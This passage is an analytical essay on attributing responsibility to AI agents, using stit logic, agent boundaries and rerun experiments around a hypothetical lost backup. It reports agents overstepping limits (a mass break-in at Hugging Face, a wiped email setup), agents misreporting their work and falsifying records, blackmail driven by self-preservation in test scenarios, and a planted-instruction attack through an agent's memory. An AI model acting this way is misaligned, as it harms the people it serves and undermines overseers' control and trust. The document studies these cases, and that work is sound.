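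Interruptions by others are harder to handle. If an administrator might have shut down the server at any time, the agent's strategy never guaranteed the loss. Müller concedes that perhaps nobody ever has a strategy that guarantees anything of interest, since a knife can break or an earthquake can strike while someone peels an apple. He suggests using models that contain only the possibilities relevant to the situation, which again leaves much to the modeler's judgment.

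It is also unclear what counts as a program's current strategy. Müller treats people's plans as objective facts that can matter in court. A plan the model has written down is an obvious candidate, but the model may not stick to it. The company could check by restarting the agent many times from 1:50. If the agent deletes the folder in 98 of 100 restarts, the written plan describes well what the agent was doing.

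### How much detail is enough?

Defining an AI system's options also requires dividing time into steps. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use separate time steps, which suits software. They describe a legal power as a possible choice that guarantees a result in the next step, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary, since a result two steps away might also count. The maintenance agent can destroy the backup in one step at 2 a.m. if a step is one command, but not if a step is one token.

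The most detailed model available may not be the safest one to use. Sergot gives an example of two agents in a room with a doorway too narrow for both. One leaves and the other stays. In a simple model, both agents see to it that the second stays, the second by staying and the first by using the doorway. A more detailed model might show that the second agent also tried to leave, and that it can never get through when the first is trying. In that model, only the first agent sees to it that the second stays. Sergot sees no general reason to prefer the more detailed model, and doubts that a most detailed one exists. A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations below the level of tokens, and it would be odd to look for the agent's choice among them.

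Another of Sergot's examples involves an action that an agent could take but never does. Two cyclists meet on a path and will crash unless both swerve left or both swerve right. One always swerves left, like a machine. If the model includes only swerving left for this cyclist, the other is solely responsible for any crash. If it also includes swerving right, the two bring about the crash together, and neither does so alone. Sergot finds this "slightly disturbing" and knows of no principle for choosing between the models.

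### Missing and improbable options

The same problem arises with an AI agent that almost never refuses. Suppose the scaffold gives the maintenance agent two tools and an instruction to use one, and either tool would destroy the folder. If these are the agent's only options, the loss is already settled and is attributable to the developer rather than the agent. But if the agent can also refuse, the loss is still avoidable, and using either tool meets both conditions.

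A model can nearly always write "I won't do this", but what happens next depends on the scaffold, which might end the task, repeat the instruction or run a default command. Refusing counts as an option only if it changes what happens to the folder. Stopping doesn't count either if the scaffold just restarts the agent. Asking an administrator for permission is a real option if the agent can wait for a reply, even when no one is awake to answer, because the folder stays where it is in the meantime.

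An AI agent may have options that aren't on its list of tools. If it has no tool for copying folders, it can't copy one just by writing a request for such a tool. But if it can run arbitrary commands and has the right permissions, it may be able to write its own copying program.

Training can also make an option extremely unlikely. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing to use either destructive tool. If any possible message counts as an option, the agent could have refused. If engineers then restrict sampling to the 50 most probable tokens at each step, refusal may become impossible, which would make the loss unavoidable. The agent would almost certainly behave the same way for a million nights under either setting, so it would be strange for attribution to depend on the sampling setting.

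It makes sense to count something as an option for an agent if a good reason would lead the agent to do it. Suppose an agent told to delete a company's folder refuses one time in a billion, and the company then adds a note that the folder holds its only backup. If the refusal rate rises to 90%, refusing was already an option, but the agent had seen no reason to take it. If the rate stays at one in a billion whatever the note contains, refusing is effectively not an option.

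### What makes something an option?

Philosophers face a similar problem when describing people's options. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz discusses a physician, Jill, who can give a patient one of three drugs. Drug A relieves the symptoms. One of drugs B and C cures the patient and the other kills him, but Jill doesn't know which is which. Like the bettor who can't see the coin, she can get the best result but doesn't know how. If we listed "cure the patient" among her options, we would have to advise her to choose it. Schwarz concludes that when we assess a decision from the agent's own point of view, we must describe the options so that the agent can tell which option each choice amounts to.

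This requirement excludes many of the 10²⁵⁰ messages. For example, one might contain the password to a locked archive holding another copy of the backup. The agent could send that message but has no way of identifying it, so it would be unreasonable to say the agent chose not to recover the copy.

Schwarz's requirement also favors treating attempts, rather than their results, as options. Jill's package might be empty, or she might have a seizure before she can open it, so strictly she can be sure only of trying. Schwarz compares this with designing a robot, where the same electrical signal may lift the robot's arm or press it against a wall, depending on where the robot is standing. The robot should therefore choose between motor commands and learn separately what each command tends to do. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent is the text of a tool call.

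People don't usually think about motor commands, though. In a restaurant, Schwarz chooses between pizza and pasta and leaves the exact words and the movements of his tongue and lips to lower-level processes. This works because the different ways of ordering pasta have much the same results. It would be different if the dish had a long name he worried about mispronouncing. Likewise, we can ignore the difference between two commands that delete the same folder, but one wrong token in the folder's name may matter a great deal.

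The comparison with human bodies is imperfect. Nobody records the many tiny finger movements a person makes when typing a command, but engineers can read the probability of every token, which makes tokens look more like separate choices than they are. People also keep roughly the same range of movements from day to day and can usually stand still, whereas a developer can change what an AI agent is able to do by editing a file, and can remove its option to do nothing.

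Two of Schwarz's other points help with improbable options. Many philosophers think that someone with a severe fear of spiders can't try to touch one. Schwarz suspects that the fear makes the option very unattractive without removing it. That view supports testing whether a strong enough reason changes what a model does. Schwarz also points out that we judge options by what would follow from them. Jack would hire a limousine only if he were rich, but that is no reason to hire one. To find out what a refusal would have led to, the company should insert a refusal into the agent's transcript and continue from there, rather than imagine a differently trained model that would have been more likely to refuse.

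### Choosing the options for an investigation

For most incidents, the tool call is a sensible starting point, because it is where the agent's text begins to affect other things. A candidate option should then pass three tests, shown here with examples from the night of the lost backup.

| Candidate option | Would it have worked? | Could the agent have picked it out? | Would a good reason have led the agent to take it? | Count it? |
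| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the folder alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask an administrator and wait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the folder to a machine it can't reach | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enter a password it has never seen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refuse, if no context makes this likely | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The third test is the most debatable, since it would also excuse an agent that training had made indifferent to good reasons. The loss may then no longer be the agent's doing in the stit sense, but the delete command still caused it, and the company would have good reason to examine the training.

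The investigator should settle the list of options before deciding whom to blame, because a finer division makes it easier to attribute an outcome to the agent. It also helps to try another reasonable division. Adding "ask an administrator" to the maintenance agent's options doesn't change whether it saw to the loss by deleting the folder, but splitting the deletion into moving the folder to the trash and emptying the trash does. If restarts show that the agent nearly always empties the trash after filling it, the two calls are better treated as a single action that began with the first.

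## Where does the AI agent end and its environment begin?

We can list an agent's options only if we know what belongs to the agent. For a person, the skin is usually a good enough boundary, but an AI agent has no such physical boundary, and different people supply and control the parts that shape its behavior.

| Part | What it contributes | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The probability of each possible next token | The company that trained the model |
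| System instructions | A role and standing rules | The developer or owner |
| User's request | The task | Whoever is talking to the agent |
| Scaffold | The loop that calls the model and runs its commands | The scaffold's developer |
| Memory | Notes that last from one call to the next | The agent, and anyone else who can edit the files |
| Tools and permissions | What the agent's commands can affect | The owner or an administrator |
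| Overseers | Approval, blocking and shutdown | Staff or monitoring programs |

Even these divisions are blurry. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of AI agents misbehave. The agents could edit their own standing instructions, which were ordinary text files much like their notes.

The parts also work together, so it is hard to credit a success to just one of them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of server programming, ran GPT-5 in several scaffolds. The model solved about half of the tasks in one scaffold and less than 20% in another.

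### One deletion, three boundaries

Suppose the maintenance agent's model replies that the folder may be important and that it is stopping. The reply doesn't contain the command that the scaffold requires, so the scaffold runs a fallback its developer wrote for such cases, which picks one of the available tools at random. This time it picks the delete tool, and the company loses its backup.

| What we count as the agent | What the agent did | What its environment did | Did the agent deliberatively see to the loss? |
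| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Declined to delete the folder | The scaffold picked the delete tool | No, because its reply left open whether the backup would survive |
| The model and the scaffold | Deleted the folder | Nothing relevant | Yes, if the random pick counts as part of the agent |
| The company, including its software | Deleted its own backup | Nothing relevant | Yes, on the same condition |

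The events are the same in every row, but where the boundary is drawn determines whether the random pick counts as something the agent did or something that happened to it.

The best boundary depends on what the investigator wants to decide. A company deciding whether to retrain the model should draw it around the model, which behaved well. A company choosing between finished products should include the scaffold. A customer whose files were in the backup has little reason to care which of the company's programs deleted them.

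Whatever the boundary, it should be the same for successes and failures. A developer who counts the scaffold as part of the agent when reporting a high test score can't fairly exclude it when something goes wrong.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices of this kind. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals and adapts what it does to pursue them. They then argue that each condition depends on a prior commitment:

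- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not count as part of the person. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its random-number generator and its whole neural network, or only around the network's last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which variables we put in the causal model.
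- **Goals.** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having that goal, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. We need some principle to exclude goals like these.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these four commitments together a reference frame. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of frames to later work.

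The argument that a frame is needed is convincing, but the further claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is less so. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet people who agree on the frame can still be right or wrong about how fast a train is going. Once the company has decided what it wants to know about the lost backup, some boundaries are clearly more useful than others.

Enactivists, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves, hold that an agent must set its own boundary rather than have observers choose it, as Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*. Abel and colleagues nevertheless take their definition largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and others that Fourie cites for this stricter requirement. Even if programs are not agents by the enactivist standard, the company still has to decide whether to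 fix the model or the scaffold.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, not a property of an individual system. Observers may therefore disagree about it. They also warn that calling models agents can shift blame away from the companies that make them. For example, "the AI deleted the backup" leaves out the developer who wrote the fallback. But the investigator can avoid this by saying which parts "the AI" includes, without giving up the word "agent".

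List argues that free will in an AI system would belong to the system as a whole rather than to the computer or the software, just as we say that a person has free will and not that their brain does. The agent is therefore not tied to particular hardware. If the company moves the maintenance agent to another server at midnight, the same agent is still at work at 2 a.m.

The boundary of "the system as a whole" is less clear, but List's test of good explanation helps. Nothing the model represented or aimed at explains why the fallback picked the delete tool, so there is little reason to see the deletion as the choice of a larger agent made up of model and scaffold. Abel and colleagues mention explanatory power as one possible way to choose a frame, so the two views may often agree in practice. They differ on whether agency exists before anyone picks a frame, as List thinks it does.

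### Who did it if a user gave the order?

Most AI agents act because somebody asked them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should not regard such systems as acting on their own, because people initiate, supervise and manage what they do, which makes their agency part of a collaboration. List discusses an objection based on Nyholm's work and replies that a system can make choices while it is active even if it needs a prompt to become active. He compares such a system to an animal that hibernates. He adds that some systems, such as a drone that watches a coastline, could work for long periods on open-ended tasks.

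*Agents of Chaos* gives Nyholm some support, because people initiated most of the agents' actions. The scaffold woke each agent every 30 minutes so that it could continue with its own plans, but the agents rarely did, perhaps partly because the scheduling software was unreliable.

But a request can initiate an action without settling whether it happens. In the same experiment, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. The difference may have come from their memories, their earlier conversations or random draws.

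What the user sees to depends on what the instruction leaves open:

| Instruction and agent | What the user brings about | What the agent brings about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Free up some space", and the agent picks a folder | The agent has a task, and some folder will probably go | This particular folder is gone |
| "Delete tmp_old", and the agent could refuse | The deletion is very likely | The folder is gone |
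| "Delete tmp_old", and the agent can't do anything else | The folder is gone | Nothing, in the deliberative sense |

The more reliably an agent obeys its user, the closer it is to being a tool, and the more its actions are the user's doing.

For the instruction in the middle row, the probability is more useful to attribute than an obligation, because a developer who writes instructions for a program mainly wants to change its behavior and can measure how much the instructions change it. Belnap and Perloff would say that the instruction creates an obligation, like Queen Anne's order to d'Artagnan, and they deny that the point of an order is to get people to act.

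Sometimes the agent itself suggests the action. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. It suggested resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher approved this twice. Ash then wiped the setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

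The paper asks who was at fault: the researcher, Ash, the owner who set no access controls, the developers who gave Ash wide powers, or the company that trained the model. The owner, the developers and the company had made a reset possible before the conversation began. The researcher made it likely, and Ash's command guaranteed the loss of access, though the secret was never deleted.

### Planted instructions

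An attacker can also hide instructions in something the agent reads. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher kept editing the document. The additions included a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash removed the listed people from the server and, on one of the holidays, tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

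It is tempting to say that the researcher saw to it that Ash deliberately removed people. In the stit sense, this is impossible. Suppose an edit on Monday guaranteed that Ash would deliberatively see to a removal on Tuesday. Ash then needs a history through Tuesday's moment of choice on which the removal doesn't happen. Monday's edit can't have excluded that history while keeping the others, because they had not yet divided. So the edit left open whether Ash would remove anyone. (This argument doesn't need the independence assumption, unlike the one for simultaneous choices.)

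If the edit made the removal certain, the attacker removed the people and Ash was only the means. If Ash could still have refused, Ash removed them and the attacker made this more likely. The owner could test which is closer to the truth by rerunning Ash with and without the planted text. If Ash removes people in 98% of runs with the text and never without it, the attacker has nearly all the control. If the figure with the text is 30%, much more depends on Ash.

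In a separate test, an agent rejected malicious instructions that a researcher had hidden in coded text, an image and fake administrator commands. The constitution may have worked better than these instructions because Ash had helped to write it and kept a link to it in memory.

If we count the linked document as part of Ash, the attacker changed the agent itself, which is more like altering someone's values than lying to them. If we count it as part of the environment, Ash acted on false information about the rules. The second description seems to fit the ban list better, since the list gave invented reasons for the bans. False information is a weaker excuse in the holiday case, because an instruction to manipulate others into shutting down is suspicious whoever wrote it.

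*Agents of Chaos* points out that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. An agent therefore cannot reliably tell its owner's rules from text that a stranger has added.

### Two copies of one model

Suppose the company runs two copies of the maintenance agent as a safety check, and the server deletes a folder only if both copies request it. If both have the same context, settings and seed, they give the same answer, apart from rare rounding differences.

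| | Copy 2 requests deletion | Copy 2 does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 1 requests deletion | Backup gone | Cannot happen |
| Copy 1 does not | Cannot happen | Backup safe |

The two impossible squares violate independence. Copy 1 requests deletion only on histories where copy 2 does too, so copy 1's request alone guarantees the loss. By the same reasoning, copy 1 also sees to it that copy 2 sees to the loss, although neither copy has any influence on the other. This repeats the mistake about the jumper and the screamer.

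Belnap and Perloff expected any counterexample to independence to be as peculiar as quantum physics, but anyone with two computers can produce this one. They could reply that once the seed is fixed, neither copy has a choice, so no choices violate independence. Someone who follows List and credits each copy with real alternatives under a coarse description can't give this reply, and must give up independence for copies.

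We can treat the copies in three ways:

| Treatment | Who brought about the loss? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent acting in two places | That one agent | Fails if the copies read different text |
| A group of independent agents | The pair, but neither copy alone | Treats the impossible squares as possible |
| Dependent agents with a common cause | Each request was a but-for cause, and neither caused the other | Shows what depended on what, but not what anyone could choose |

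When copies are identical, it seems best to count their decision once, as the decision of one agent. The model with a common cause is still useful for working out what would have happened if an administrator had stopped one copy. The other copy would still have requested deletion, but the backup would have survived because the server needed both requests.

Giving the copies different seeds makes their random draws independent, but their mistakes may still be correlated. Suppose the model wrongly requests deletion for 10 folders in 100. If these errors are random and equally likely on any folder, both copies will be wrong about only 1 folder in 100 on average. But if the model always gets the same 10 folders wrong, both copies will be wrong about all 10 whatever their seeds, so adding the second copy doesn't help.

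Doug and Mira made a similar mistake when a researcher posing as their owner emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rightly disbelieved the email, and each treated the other's agreement as support. But both had checked the claim by asking the chat account that the email said was stolen, so if the claim had been true, both would have been wrong.

### Teams of agents

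Copies of a model with different tasks and contexts can choose differently, and a team of copies may behave differently from a single one. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the results showed which goal the agents favored.

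With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's record on its own, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

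Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This is strong evidence but not proof, because another language model labeled the behaviors from transcripts. This explanation fit the news task less well.

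The weights were the same in both arrangements, so they can't explain the difference by themselves. If we treat one programmer as the agent, it may have done its own part correctly, with the dangerous program arising from its environment, but if we treat the whole team as the agent, then the agent built that program. The people who designed the team also affected the outcome by deciding how to divide the work.

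Naumov and Tao use "diffusion of responsibility" differently, to mean an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. Srinivasan and colleagues ask whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to do so in a team. A programmer that never ran the finished program may have been able to prevent a harm it didn't know about. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent assigned to check the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help.

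### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 agents joined the attack, and at least one refused. The test used more than one model, and some agents coordinated others by assigning them tasks. Of 533 agents already in contact with one another before the attack, over 90% quickly took part, even though agents recognized that it was outside their assigned work.

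The 700 seem better described as dependent agents than as one agent or 700 independent culprits. Such a high rate of joining suggests that they shared a tendency, or that their situation affected nearly all of them in the same way. Their training and the design of the test can explain why so many joined. But treating them as one agent would hide the coordinators and the few agents that made the main discoveries. The records of individual agents show who organized the attack and who followed.

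Most of the 700 were probably dispensable, so under the but-for test those agents would not be individually responsible. Sergot's idea of a contributor is fairer here because it also covers agents that others could have replaced. If an agent could have refused a coordinator's order, the resulting action is not solely the coordinator's doing.

Attributing particular steps to particular agents is harder than describing the group. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records.

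## How can choice and chance be separated in tests of AI agents?

Most methods for separating an agent's choices from chance rely on rerunning the agent or on scores from many past runs. Unlike an accident investigator, who sees a crash only once, a company that keeps its maintenance agent's software and logs can put the agent back in the same situation a thousand times. It can also change one thing and see what else changes.

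### Splitting a score into skill and luck

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. To learn well, it should repeat the actions that raised its score and ignore gains that came from luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) gives the example of two people who buy lottery tickets. Only one wins, but every set of numbers has the same expected prize, so the win was due entirely to luck and not to the winner's choice of numbers.

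To generalize this, they treat nature as an imaginary agent that moves after each of the program's actions, a device Belnap had accepted only as a mathematical convenience. If we give early and late rewards equal weight, the score G of a run is:

> G = V(s₀) + Σ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

V(s₀) is the average score from the starting situation if the agent follows its usual policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A is an action's contribution, which is the expected score just after the agent takes it minus the expected score just before. B is nature's contribution, which is the expected score in the situation that actually follows minus the expected score just after the action. Adding V(s₀) to all the A and B terms along a run gives exactly the final score, because the intermediate values cancel.

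Suppose the maintenance agent leaves old folders alone 80% of the time and compresses them the other 20%, and the company scores a lost backup as −1. The average score is 0.8 × (−0.01) + 0.2 × (−0.10) = −0.028.

| What happened | Average | Agent's choice | Luck | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compressed, backup lost | −0.028 | −0.072 | −0.90 | −1 |
| Compressed, backup safe | −0.028 | −0.072 | +0.10 | 0 |
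| Left alone, backup lost | −0.028 | +0.018 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Left alone, backup safe | −0.028 | +0.018 | +0.01 | 0 |

In the top row, luck accounts for 90% of the loss, whereas the excess-risk calculation attributed 90% of the risk to the choice to compress. The two results are consistent. If the agent compresses the folder on 100 nights, the company loses 10 backups. Luck cancels out over those nights (10 × −0.90 + 90 × 0.10 = 0), while the choice contributes −0.072 every night, or −7.2 in total. So 7.2 of the 10 losses come from compressing the folder instead of following the agent's usual, safer behavior. If we compare compressing with always leaving the folder alone, the choice contributes −0.09 a night, which accounts for 9 of the 10 losses, the same 90% as in the excess-risk calculation. The excess-risk share assigns those 9 losses to the nights when the company lost a backup. The skill-luck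 split spreads them over all 100 nights, which fits Broersen's view that a risky decision is equally bad however it turns out.

The credit a choice receives depends heavily on the comparison policy. An agent that compresses the folder every night has an average score of −0.10, so compared with its own policy, the choice to compress contributes nothing. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets no credit or blame by this standard, however reckless it is. But the formula holds for any policy, including one the agent doesn't follow, so the company can compare all its agents with one fixed standard, such as always leaving the folder alone.

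What counts as luck also depends on what we include in the situation. In the bet on a coin under a cup, suppose a win scores 1, the coin shows heads, and the bettor usually picks each side half the time. If the situation includes the hidden coin, a bet on heads contributes +0.5 and luck contributes nothing. If it includes only what the bettor can see, the bet contributes nothing and luck contributes +0.5. Including only what the agent can see is better for judging decisions, though including the hidden coin is closer to the deliberative stit.

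The split also counts the agent's own random draws as choices. Take the model that erases an audit log 3 times in 100, with compliance scored as −1 and refusal as 0. Its average is −0.03, so when it happens to comply, the split attributes the remaining −0.97 to choice. The average term is a better measure for someone who thinks only the probabilities belong to the model.

Pan and Schölkopf tested the idea by training programs on five simplified video games. In the games with random events, the programs that learned best tracked both their own contributions and nature's. In the games without random events, the luck term made no difference, as the theory predicts. The main difficulty is that nature's contribution depends on how likely each next situation was. Researchers seldom know this, so Pan and Schölkopf trained another neural network to estimate it. If the company underestimates how often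 compression corrupts a file, it will blame luck for a bad choice.

### Effects that pass through other agents

With several agents, one agent's action may change the outcome mainly by changing what the others do. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this indirect effect from the action's direct effect on the environment. In the main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment at each step, and the clinician can override it. The treatment fails, but Triantafyllou and colleagues estimate that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

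To split this 82%, they first keep the actual treatment at step 10 but let the clinician and the AI behave afterwards as they would have after the override. This alone would have raised the chance of success to about 37%. The remaining 45 or so percentage points come from the override's effect on the patient's condition. They then divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds to a group over every order in which the members could join. Without this method, the separate effects don't add up to the total, and in their tests the discrepancy reached 95%.

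Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that if the clinician could not have predicted how the AI would respond, they should bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10, because the remaining 26.5% of the effect depended on the AI's later behavior.

Another of their experiments has a less convincing result. In it, a language model plans deliveries and gives orders to two programs that move objects around a grid. When the researchers forced one program to pick up a different object, the planner sent it to a different destination. The planner still got a share of zero because it can't move anything itself. Any agent that acts only by instructing others would also get zero, including the agents that assigned tasks during the break-in at Hugging Face.

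The method also needs an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, because several causal models can fit the same records but imply different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a form of monotonicity, much like the assumption behind the figure of 0.9 for compression. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

### How much could the agent have controlled?

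Empowerment measures an agent's control over its surroundings before it acts. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Let A be the agent's action, S′ the later state of the environment, and H entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits.

> **Empowerment** = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is high if the agent's options can lead to varied results. H(S′ | A) is low if each option has a predictable result. Empowerment is high only if both are true, so it is a graded counterpart of the freedom and reliability conditions.

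If we care only about whether the backup survives, the most control anyone could have is 1 bit.

| The maintenance agent's situation | Empowerment over the backup |
| --- | --- |
| It can delete the folder, compress it or leave it alone | About 0.96 bits |
| It can only compress it or leave it alone | About 0.03 bits |
| The disk is already dead | 0 |

Withdrawing permission to delete removes nearly all of the agent's control, because the two remaining options have such similar results. The measure is useful for deciding which permissions to grant but not for attributing a loss, since an agent with all three options has 0.96 bits of empowerment whether it deletes the folder or leaves it alone.

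### Would the agent adapt if its actions had different effects?

The methods so far rely on an assumption about which parts of a system make decisions. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment to identify those parts. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe will block the water, but it won't change shape if someone widens the pipe. A company that sets its prices to maximize profit will change them if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price.

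Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor with three squares in a row. The mouse starts in the middle and tries to go left or right, but it slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gives the mouse a 70% chance of finding it, and heading left a 30% chance. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the odds reverse, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice will head left.

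To test whether some variable is a decision, the experimenters:

1. change how the variable's effects come about, in a way the system can learn about, and see whether the system's behavior changes;
2. cut the variable off from everything it affects, and check that such changes no longer make a difference.

The mouse passes because it adapts to the ice but would have no reason to if its movements didn't affect where it ended up. A further test identifies the system's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop caring about the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

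The company can apply this to the delete command by changing the tool so that deleting a folder no longer frees space, and saying so in the tool's description. If the maintenance agent then stops deleting folders, it was probably deleting them to free space. The company could instead make every deletion reversible and say so. If the agent deletes folders just as often as before, the threat of permanent loss was not influencing its behavior. This would suggest that any loss was a side effect, though that would not excuse it.

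This test is stricter than List's condition of causal control, which a thermostat can pass. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns it on when the room gets cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count a reinforcement learning process as an agent but generally not the program it produces, because that program no longer learns. Language-model agents seem to be an exception, because although their weights are fixed too, they can read that a tool now works differently and change what they do within the same run.

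The procedure provably finds the right decisions and goals only under strong assumptions, including that each agent always picks the best available action and breaks ties consistently. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result can depend on how the researcher draws the model. The model contains an agent if it includes extra variables for how each part works but not if it leaves them out, although both versions represent essentially the same situation. The paper favors treating agency as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. The test also can't show the company that a particular delete command caused a particular loss, only that delete commands are decisions in general.

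### Rerunning a language model from the middle

A language model's possible outputs form a tree, because sampling can continue a text in many ways. Each branching point is a partial text, and each path ends in a complete text. Researchers can explore this tree by stopping the model partway through a text and having it finish many times from that point.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They started from a single answer. At each token, they tried up to ten alternatives that the model had considered at least 5% likely, and had it complete the text 30 times from each. They could then estimate the chance of every final answer at each position in the text:

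> chance of an answer at a given position = Σ (probability of token w) × (chance of that answer after w), summed over the possible tokens w

In one run, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the model sampled "Mia", and almost every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In another run, the answer to a math problem depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. Such sudden shifts appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to exam questions and 7% of short stories. These percentages come from GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and may not apply to current ones, but the method works with any model whose token probabilities are available.

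Rerunning the agent is also expensive, because each answer took about a million tokens of reruns and cost about $2. No finite number of reruns can establish that an outcome is settled in the stit sense. If the company restarts its agent 100 times from some point and loses the backup every time, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of loss from there is at least 97%.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences instead of tokens. They used ten hard math problems that an open reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in the model's reasoning, they compared the final answers in 100 reruns that kept the sentence with those in 100 reruns that started just before it. They ignored reruns in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a similar meaning.

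> **importance of a sentence** = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference to the final answers.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than those that carried out calculations. The calculations had appeared more important under an older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be necessary for the answer but already inevitable once the model has adopted a plan. Similarly, reruns would show that most of the risk from the maintenance agent's delete command arose before the closing quotation mark.

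### Did the stated reason make a difference?

A model may give a reason that did not influence its action. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Models in this position sometimes blackmail him. Their reasoning can include sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

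Removing such a sentence once is not enough, because the model may write something similar a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept removing it until the idea stopped reappearing, then compared the results of those reruns with the originals. Across four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals. Removing them made almost no difference to whether the model resorted to blackmail, but removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

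The conclusion that the sentences about survival did not cause the decision seems well supported for this scenario. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that the models had no drive to preserve themselves, since a model could have one without expressing it. Because a model can also state a fact that doesn't affect its decision, the maintenance agent's writing "this is the only copy" doesn't show that the fact influenced its command.

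They also found that inserting a handwritten sentence about ethics or doubt usually had little effect, partly because the model ignored it or quickly overrode it. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these changes eliminated blackmail. A company that wants to know what would have followed a refusal should therefore try to sample a refusal from the model before writing one by hand.

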